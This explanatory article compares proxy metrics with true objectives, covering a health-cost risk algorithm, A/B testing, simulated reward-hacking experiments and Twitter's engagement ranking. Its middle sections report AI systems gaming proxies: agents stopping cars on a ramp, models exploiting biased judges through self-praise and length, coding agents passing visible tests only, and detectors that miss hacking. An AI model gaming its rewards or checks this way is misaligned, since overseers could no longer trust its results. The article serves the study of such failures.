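# Proxy metrics and true objectives in deployed systems: what later measurements showed

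## What is a proxy metric, and when can its gap from the true objective be measured?

A proxy metric is a number that people use to train, tune or judge a system when what they care about is harder to record. For example, a social network ranks posts by how likely a user is to click on them, and the seller of an AI coding assistant counts how many of its suggestions programmers accept. The true objective is what the makers or users want from the system, such as posts worth reading or working software sooner. The proxy–objective gap is the difference between the result on the proxy and the result of a separate measurement of the objective.

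In a simulated environment, researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can always compute the gap between it and the proxy. Nobody has that number for a live product, and people can argue for years about whether clicks or ratings mislead without measuring the gap. Occasionally someone later measures the true objective, which is harder to measure than the proxy. This has happened for social media feeds, AI coding assistants and chatbots, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. One of the best-documented cases is an older one from American health care.

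### An algorithm that predicted cost

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

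The score was a forecast of the patient's medical spending in the coming year, which the software computed from the previous year's insurance claims without using race. Cost was therefore the proxy metric, and the true objective was to find the patients who most needed care. To compare the two, Obermeyer and colleagues needed an independent measure, meaning a later measurement of the objective, one the system was not optimised for. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's health records.

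The score predicted cost accurately. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients, a difference of 26.3%. This gap arose because Black patients received less care when they were ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so a score that accurately predicted spending ranked them below equally ill white patients.

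Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how closing the gap would change which patients were flagged for help. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That result is the share of flagged patients who are Black, not the share of Black patients who are flagged. The swapping also relied on how ill people turned out to be, information that is unavailable when a forecast is made. The same researchers got a more realistic figure by training new models on the hospital's data, changing only the quantity to be predicted. The top 3% of patients was 14.1% Black under the model that predicted cost and 26.7% Black under the model that predicted chronic conditions. The better proxy nearly doubled the share but left it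 well below the simulated ideal.

The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum still called the study's conclusion "misleading", arguing that the score is one input among many and the doctor's judgement matters most. The hospital's enrolment figures give little support to that defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that chance could easily produce.

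### Why companies use proxies, and how they test them

There are sound statistical reasons for relying on a proxy. Online companies try out most changes in an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product, such as a feed with a new ranking rule or one with the old rule. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that these tests typically last between three days and three months, but the business outcomes those platforms prioritise take quarters or years to appear.

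An outcome that arrives in time may still be too noisy to use. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) analysed 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. The company's goal was short-term profit, which was the least reliable of 70 metrics. Only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects across experiments reflected real differences, compared with 76% for the median proxy candidate.

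A company can combine the two. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes a rule for use at Netflix. ("North star" is the industry's name for the metric that directly measures success, such as whether subscribers stay.) Let *P* be a test's estimated effect on the proxy and *Y* its estimated effect on the north star. The company launches a change if

*Z* = *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*

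is significantly above zero, where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The best value of *a* falls toward zero as the test gets larger, because a big enough sample measures *Y* well by itself. It rises the more closely true effects on the proxy have tracked true effects on the north star in past experiments. Somebody, in other words, has to have measured both. And a north star is the company's objective. Whether a subscriber who stays is also better off is a question the formula leaves alone.

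Outside researchers who want to answer that kind of question have two main tools. One is a randomised trial, in which they assign people at random to a treatment or control group and measure an outcome of their own choosing. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reported such a trial of a care programme in Camden, New Jersey, for patients with very high use of health services. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look as if the programme had caused a fall of 38 percentage points. Amy Finkelstein, the economist who led the trial, told MIT News that the programme looked like a huge success if you considered only the enrolled patients, but that admissions in the control group had fallen similarly.

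When no one can run a trial, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, which is a change made for other reasons that lets an outsider estimate cause and effect. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, give the example of Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, which took effect in 2018. England had no such law, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries. But people were not randomly assigned to live in Scotland or England, so anything else that changed in only one country can be mistaken for an effect of the price.

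Results from such studies come in many units, so researchers often convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome typically varies from person to person. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that changes to a social media feed typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD. An increase of 0.05 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

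### Optimisation pressure

A proxy that tracks the objective well today may stop doing so once people optimise for it. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system is pushed toward its proxy, whether through more training, a more capable model or a larger weight on the proxy. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team that wants to raise day-7 activity can send users a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity then rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity.

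A closer fit to the proxy can do harm even when nobody games the metric. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalyzed the health-cost data using simple and complex models and found that, when cost is the only target available, leaving out some predictors can make the tool both fairer and more accurate about medical need. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows a similar effect with diabetes, which many people have without ever being diagnosed. A model trained on diagnoses gets worse at finding diabetes when insurance status is added as an input, presumably because insurance helps to predict who sees a doctor.

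### Trained on, selected by, reported by

People can mean different things when they say that a company "maximises" clicks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a metric, from the terms in its ranking formula up to company-wide goals. Three situations matter for judging evidence about proxies.

Optimization pressure is strongest when a system is trained on the proxy or built to rank by it. For example, a feed that scores every post by its predicted chance of a click applies the proxy to each item it shows, many millions of times a day.

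A company can also use the proxy to choose which version of a system to launch. Engineers build several versions for various reasons, run an A/B test and keep the one with the most clicks. Each decision optimizes for the proxy only mildly, because engineers can choose only among the versions they built, but the effects add up over many decisions. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

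Some proxies are used only to report on a product, not to optimise it. For example, a vendor might advertise its coding assistant's acceptance rate without training on it or using it to choose between versions. A gap between acceptance and productivity would then show that the rate is a poor measure of productivity, but it would not be evidence about the effects of optimisation. If the reported rate later becomes a team's target, it starts to influence what the team builds.

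The health algorithm belongs with the trained systems, although its makers trained it only to predict cost and nobody used it to drive cost up. It shows the damage from a badly chosen target, but it cannot show how the gap grows as a system pushes its proxy higher, which is the main concern in most work on simulated agents.

### Four conditions for an informative case

An outsider first needs to know what the proxy was. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it was built to predict, which is rare for commercial software. With the scores alone, they could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they could only have guessed why. Poor data on Black patients would have produced a similar pattern but required a different remedy. The proxy is harder to identify on social media, where a ranking formula often contains hundreds of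 terms besides predicted engagement, so "the feed ranks by engagement" is a simplification.

Evaluators also need a measure of the true objective that the system was not tuned to. Without one, they cannot tell a system that serves its users from one that has only learned to raise the proxy. Surveys often provide this measure, but they can lose their independence. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised had built models to predict how users would answer survey questions about individual posts, and some companies feed such predictions into their ranking. Once a platform does that, a high score on the same survey partly reflects the optimisation, so an evaluator needs a different measure.

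To show that a proxy caused a gap, researchers need its use or weight to vary. If every user gets the same click-ranked feed, researchers can show that the feed differs from what users want, but not that ranking by clicks is the reason, because the available posts may have been poor to begin with. Obermeyer and colleagues created this variation by training otherwise identical models on different targets. In other cases, it comes from an A/B test, a gradual rollout or an accident. Craig and colleagues count delivery faults, such as database errors, among the useful opportunities.

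Finally, the dates have to be known, and they are often hard to establish. In an evaluation of a new guided busway in Cambridgeshire, interviews revealed that people had been using the route before it officially opened, so the opening date was the wrong place to divide "before" from "after". Sigerson and colleagues note that in many long-running software tests, engineers keep updating the version under test, so the difference at the end reflects a series of changes. Without dates, it is also impossible to say how long a gap existed before anyone noticed.

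A case that lacks one of these can still be useful. If the gap is well measured but there is no variation, the case is good evidence that the proxy misleads but weak evidence about why. If there is variation but no independent measure, the case shows only how the proxy responds to optimization.

### The independent measure is a proxy too

The number of chronic conditions is a closer measure of illness than spending, but a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes, so a diagnosis-based label understates their risk. The true difference at the 97th percentile was therefore probably larger than 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues had a partial check in laboratory results and vital signs, which someone still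 has to collect but which do not depend on the diagnoses a doctor records. At the same risk score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

The programmes exist to benefit patients, but *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes how health systems substitute cost for benefit: they assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, and that the costliest patients are the neediest. The 2019 study tested only the second assumption. The Camden trial is a reason not to take the first for granted, although it concerned a different programme and its margin of error allows for a reduction in readmissions of up to about six percentage points.

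Satisfaction surveys are also proxies. A person who answers "was this post worth your time?" is addressing the objective, which a click does not, but the answer depends on the wording. Participants in the 2024 workshop found it hard to get anything other than a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the replies out. The choice of question is not always neutral. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms get from recording behaviour, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022).

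A gap between clicks and survey answers is a gap between two proxies, though survey answers are closer to the true objective. How far to trust it depends on whether the two proxies have different errors. For example, a patient who rarely sees a doctor has low medical costs and too few recorded diagnoses, so both measures understate the patient's need for care. When the proxy and the independent measure err in the same direction like this, the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

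## What do simulated tests with a known true reward show?

Researchers use testbeds to study what happens when a system acts to raise its own proxy metric, which the health algorithm never did. A testbed is a simulated environment for which researchers write two reward functions. They train an agent on one, which represents the proxy metric, and score it on the other, which represents the true objective. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the size of the agent's neural network, and measure how the gap between the two rewards changes. They call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that leaves the true reward low.

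Much of this work builds on two papers from 2022, one using proxies written by researchers and the other using proxies learned from preference data.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) started from four existing simulators in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In a traffic simulator, the agent drives a few of the cars while the rest follow a model of human driving. In a COVID simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules. In a medical simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane up a river and shoots at enemies.

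For each simulator, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed versions of it, making nine flawed versions in all. They trained agents on the flawed versions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward, and then scored the agents on the true reward. They raised the optimisation pressure mainly by using larger neural networks, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. As a check, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

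The flaws were of three types. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because accelerating burns fuel. A misweighting error gives one of these goals the wrong weight, such as penalising acceleration too lightly. An ontological error uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. A scope error measures too small an area. If the city monitors speed only on highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

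| Simulator | Type of error | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
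| COVID | Misweighting | Health cost penalised too lightly | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the networks grew. In four of those five, the drop was a phase transition, in which the agent's behaviour changed sharply once its capability passed a threshold.

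In the best-known example, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway, and its proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the cars on the highway a little. Larger networks learn to keep the car stopped on the ramp. To use invented numbers, suppose ten cars are on the highway. If they make room, all eleven travel at 85 km/h. If the merging car never enters, ten travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, for an average of about 91 km/h. Blocking the ramp therefore gives a higher average speed, even though the person in the stopped car never gets to work.

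In the COVID simulator, larger networks brought in restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, so they scored well on a proxy that covered health and the economy. The true reward also penalized political unpopularity, which early restrictions cause.

Researchers choose the "true" reward in a testbed, and in the glucose case their choice is debatable. The agent's proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the patient's expected bill, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger networks made the patient safer by giving more insulin, which cost more overall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same kind of simulator but made health the true reward and used a proxy that favoured cheap treatment.

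To check whether these proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, once early in training and once when the agent's proxy reward was at its highest. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both points, though lower at the second, and true reward fell anyway. The exception was the on-ramp with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. This is the paper's most famous example, and it does not support the paper's claim about proxies that look good, though other cases do.

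### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Sudden drops are hard to predict from earlier trends, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect bad agents without access to the true reward. They supplied a trusted policy, an agent that people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding. In practice, it was a small or medium-sized network. Each detector ran an unknown agent, compared its likely actions at each step with the trusted agent's in the same situation, and combined the differences into a single score.

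They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. One of the traffic tasks had seven bad agents and three acceptable ones, so there were 21 ways to pair a bad agent with an acceptable one. An AUROC of 81.0% on that task means the detector put 17 of the 21 pairs in the right order.

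Each of the three detectors scored under 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The two that averaged the differences over a run reached 88.9% on a task with a highway bottleneck, but only 52.7% and 55.4% on the blocked on-ramp. On the COVID task, one of them scored 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The third detector, which used the spread between the largest and smallest differences, scored 88.1% on COVID but 57.1% on the scope error. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, so the individual figures are rough. The method is also limited because it measures how differently an agent acts from the trusted one, not whether it does harm, and an agent that has found a better way to drive will also act differently.

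### A reward model in place of people

Companies that train chatbots often use a learned proxy called a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its score then serves as the chatbot's reward signal. Testing how far that score can be trusted would require people to judge a very large number of answers, which is expensive.

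Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results against the gold score.

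They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest proxy score. This requires no further training of the language model.

To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) for the probability after optimisation. Then

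KL = the average of log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] over answers *y* drawn from π.

A KL of 0 means nothing has changed, and a KL of 1 means the answers the model now gives are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely as before. For best-of-*n*, KL can be calculated directly as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score *R* closely followed

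*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model and how it was trained. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to *n* = 60,000.

If best-of-*n* has α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the slope of the gold-score curve is α − 2β*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = α/2β = 2. The gold score therefore reaches its peak of α²/4β = 1 at a KL of *d*² = 4.

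| Answers drawn (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score is measured in standard deviations above the original model's average. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score improves the gold score up to about 150 answers. Beyond that, the chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising while its gold score falls, which is overoptimisation. At 22,000 answers, its gold score is no higher than at six. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

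Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above average on gold. The gain on gold is only half as large, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. For the gold score to fall, this relationship has to fail for the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

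Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better gold scores. The size of the language model being optimised made little difference. The only two sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from that starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score. It worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also noted that a gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so their curves don't measure any gap between the labels people give and what people want.

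### What later work changed

The models in both papers are now old, but the rise and fall has held up well with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell. A model allowed to move far from its starting point did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

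*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-*n* and similar methods, under fairly general conditions, the true reward can change direction at most once as selection gets stricter. This explains why the curves look so simple. The true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or, as is common, rise and then fall.

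How high the peak can be depends on the data. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the relationship that the 2022 paper had looked for without finding a clean one. In their model the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Someone has collected *M* comparisons, and the optimised model may move at most a KL of *K* from its starting point. Its gain in true reward is then at most

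σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of *m* draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean, and *M* comparisons carry information about at most 2*M* answers. Searching harder than the data can support brings nothing.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For their smallest proxy model, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 80.3% for √*M*. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, roughly doubles log *M*, so the budget should also roughly double and the achievable gain should rise by about 40%. The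 law predicts the height of the peak but doesn't describe how the gold score falls beyond it. The tests still used a model in place of people, and they selected among or reweighted existing answers without training the language model.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under some ordinary "base" behaviour, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base behaviour. Average speed is a proxy by this definition because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal traffic. But human drivers almost never stop for good on an on-ramp, so the correlation can't be used to predict what happens if they do.

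They also proved how much protection a correlation gives. Let *r* be the correlation under the base behaviour. Measure the gain in proxy reward, *P*, and the gain in true reward, *T*, in standard deviations. Then

*T* ≥ (1/*r*)(*P* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

where χ² (chi-squared) is a divergence that grows quickly when the agent reaches situations that were rare before. With *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of about 0.4. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing.

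This suggests penalising χ² instead of KL, and comparing the situations an agent ends up in as well as its individual actions. In the diabetes simulator, for example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time barely differs from the base policy in any single action, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The table below gives the true reward in four testbeds (higher is better).

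| Testbed | Base behaviour | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Trained on proxy, best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The usual KL penalty on actions also prevented the collapse, and for the chatbot it was almost as good, at 16.81. But in the pandemic and glucose testbeds it did not really improve on the base behaviour. For all these figures, Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. The operator of a live system would have to choose the strength without that information.

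Other recent methods make best-of-*n* more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model, and quality then keeps improving as *n* grows. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried picking candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, and found only a modest benefit.

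### Five findings to compare with live systems

Together, the testbeds give five findings that measurements on live products could support or contradict. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

1. Optimising a proxy can do harm even when the proxy and the true objective are positively correlated. This is well supported, and a positive correlation may even speed up the harm. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with an AI judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise. When the rewarded habit was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, or more so, the model began to exploit it within about 120 training steps. When the habit was roughly half as likely in good answers, measured by odds, this took more than 450 steps. There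 were only six such runs.

2. As optimisation pressure grows, the true objective first rises and then falls. This has the most support, though the rise can be very short. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and found its accuracy already falling between steps 15 and 45 of 476, from 50% to 33%, while its proxy reward went up. Its answers grew longer and gained more citations and legal jargon.

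3. More capable systems widen the gap. Here the results conflict. Pan's larger networks did worse on the true reward, Gao's two model sizes hardly differed, and in Rafailov's experiments the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised the most. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave AI coding agents a set of visible tests and then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models had smaller gaps. One possible reason is that a larger network in a traffic simulator is only better at finding high-scoring behaviour, while a stronger language model is also better at working out what the programmer meant. Longer tasks did widen the gap: its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the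 program. There is also a theoretical case for the finding. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal brings about disaster, while random behaviour is safe and an intermediate level of capability is useful.

4. Some changes are sudden. Pan's four phase transitions appeared between networks of different sizes, so the nearest live equivalent is a jump when a company replaces one model with a larger one. Changes during training look less abrupt. In the experiments with biased judges, Wang and colleagues describe a gradual start followed by a rapid surge. Models can also relapse. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), some models stopped hacking, solved problems properly for a while and then went back to hacking. The relapse came sooner when the researchers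 limited the reward for correct solutions.

5. Comparison with a trusted policy detects only some failures. The direct evidence is Pan's small set of tests. Newer detectors mostly work differently, by having a language model read a record of what the system did. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six such models, and the best reached an AUROC of 96.2%. The four strongest that they tested on all the data were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks involving tools than on the rest.

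Some flawed proxies did no harm in simulated tests, so a live system that ranks by clicks and serves its users well would be consistent with the results. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which raised both the proxy reward and the game score, because the plane earned points for passing checkpoints.

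Whether a proxy is harmless can depend on how long training lasts. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement was one of the four harmless ones, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that kind of proxy for longer, the agent's true reward eventually fell. Two of the eight set-ups with biased judges produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had not yet come across the rewarded habits because they were so rare in those tasks.

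## Does ranking by engagement show people what they say they want?

Platforms mostly rank posts by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, viewing time and return visits. They rarely ask users for their stated preferences, meaning what people say they want to see. The most direct comparison of the two comes from a study of Twitter in early 2023. On average, users wanted the posts selected by engagement ranking very slightly more, but they wanted the political posts it selected less.

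### How a feed is ranked

Twitter published its ranking formula in March 2023, a few months before it became X. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* and found it typical of large platforms. Models trained on users' past behaviour estimate the probability that a particular user will like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

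score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

X ranks posts in the feed by a score, highest first, and still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. Viewing time is predicted in seconds, and each second has a weight of 0.004.

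Here are two posts competing for the same place, with made-up predictions and X's weights.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% × 0.5 = 0.10 | 4% × 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Chance of a reply | 2% × 5 = 0.10 | 5% × 5 = 0.25 |
| Viewing time | 10 s × 0.004 = 0.04 | 20 s × 0.004 = 0.08 |
| Score | 0.24 | 0.35 |

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the claim's score to 0.26. The claim still ranks above the photo because of the reply term, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The reply term is the same whether the user would reply "well said" or "this is a lie".

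The formula does contain some protection, because it gives negative weights to the predicted chances that the user will mute, block or report. A report has a weight of −234, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of one would subtract 0.23 and put the photo first. But someone who enjoys arguing with a post has no reason to report it.

Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all, as JOPR points out, so the large weight on replies doesn't mean that X thinks a reply is worth ten likes. But X still chooses the weight, and has changed it several times. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* relayed the first published figures, under which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 54 likes. The revised 2023 weights, listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, lowered that to 27 likes, and the 2026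 code lowers it to 10.

### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users about the posts that engagement ranking picked for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-work site. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts of their engagement-ranked timeline and covered the page so that they couldn't read the posts beforehand. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed, as Twitter's optional chronological timeline would show them.

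Participants then rated all the posts, about twenty per person, mixed together in random order. For each post, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". They also judged the author's emotions and reported their own. If they considered a post political, they answered questions about its leaning, its hostility and how it made them feel about each political side.

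The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline's ratings.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The overall gain in the first row is compatible with the loss on political posts. Suppose one post in four is political in both timelines and the units are comparable. Political posts then lower the average by 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, so nonpolitical posts must have improved by 0.14 to produce an overall effect of +0.06 (0.75 × 0.14 − 0.045 = 0.06). A company that looked only at the average would see a small gain and miss both the larger gain on nonpolitical posts and the loss on political ones.

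The average gain fits what Twitter itself had reported. The company wrote in 2019, on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, that its user surveys showed more satisfaction with the ranked timeline. It gave no figures there and did not separate political posts from other posts.

Ranking by engagement also changed behaviour as expected. Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter experiments in which the engagement timeline made people spend more time on the platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in a field experiment on X that the algorithmic feed raised engagement. The proxy metric therefore rose, while stated preference barely changed overall and fell for political posts.

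Anger is a plausible reason for the fall. In the engagement timeline, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Posts were also more partisan, by 0.24 SD. Reading them left people with a worse view of their opponents (−0.17 SD) and a slightly better view of their own side (+0.08 SD). The survey was taken minutes after reading, so it cannot show whether these changes last.

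Readers reported more happiness with the engagement timeline (+0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions. They reasoned that companies select algorithms that bring users back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. The algorithm seems to have selected posts that provoke a stronger reaction of any kind.

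The sample was younger than Twitter's American users as a whole (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a national election survey) and more Democratic (56% compared with 43%). Participants also rated twenty posts one by one, whereas people normally scroll past most posts. The audit covers a single moment. If users had already learned to write the angry posts that the algorithm promotes, the chronological timeline was angrier as a result, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

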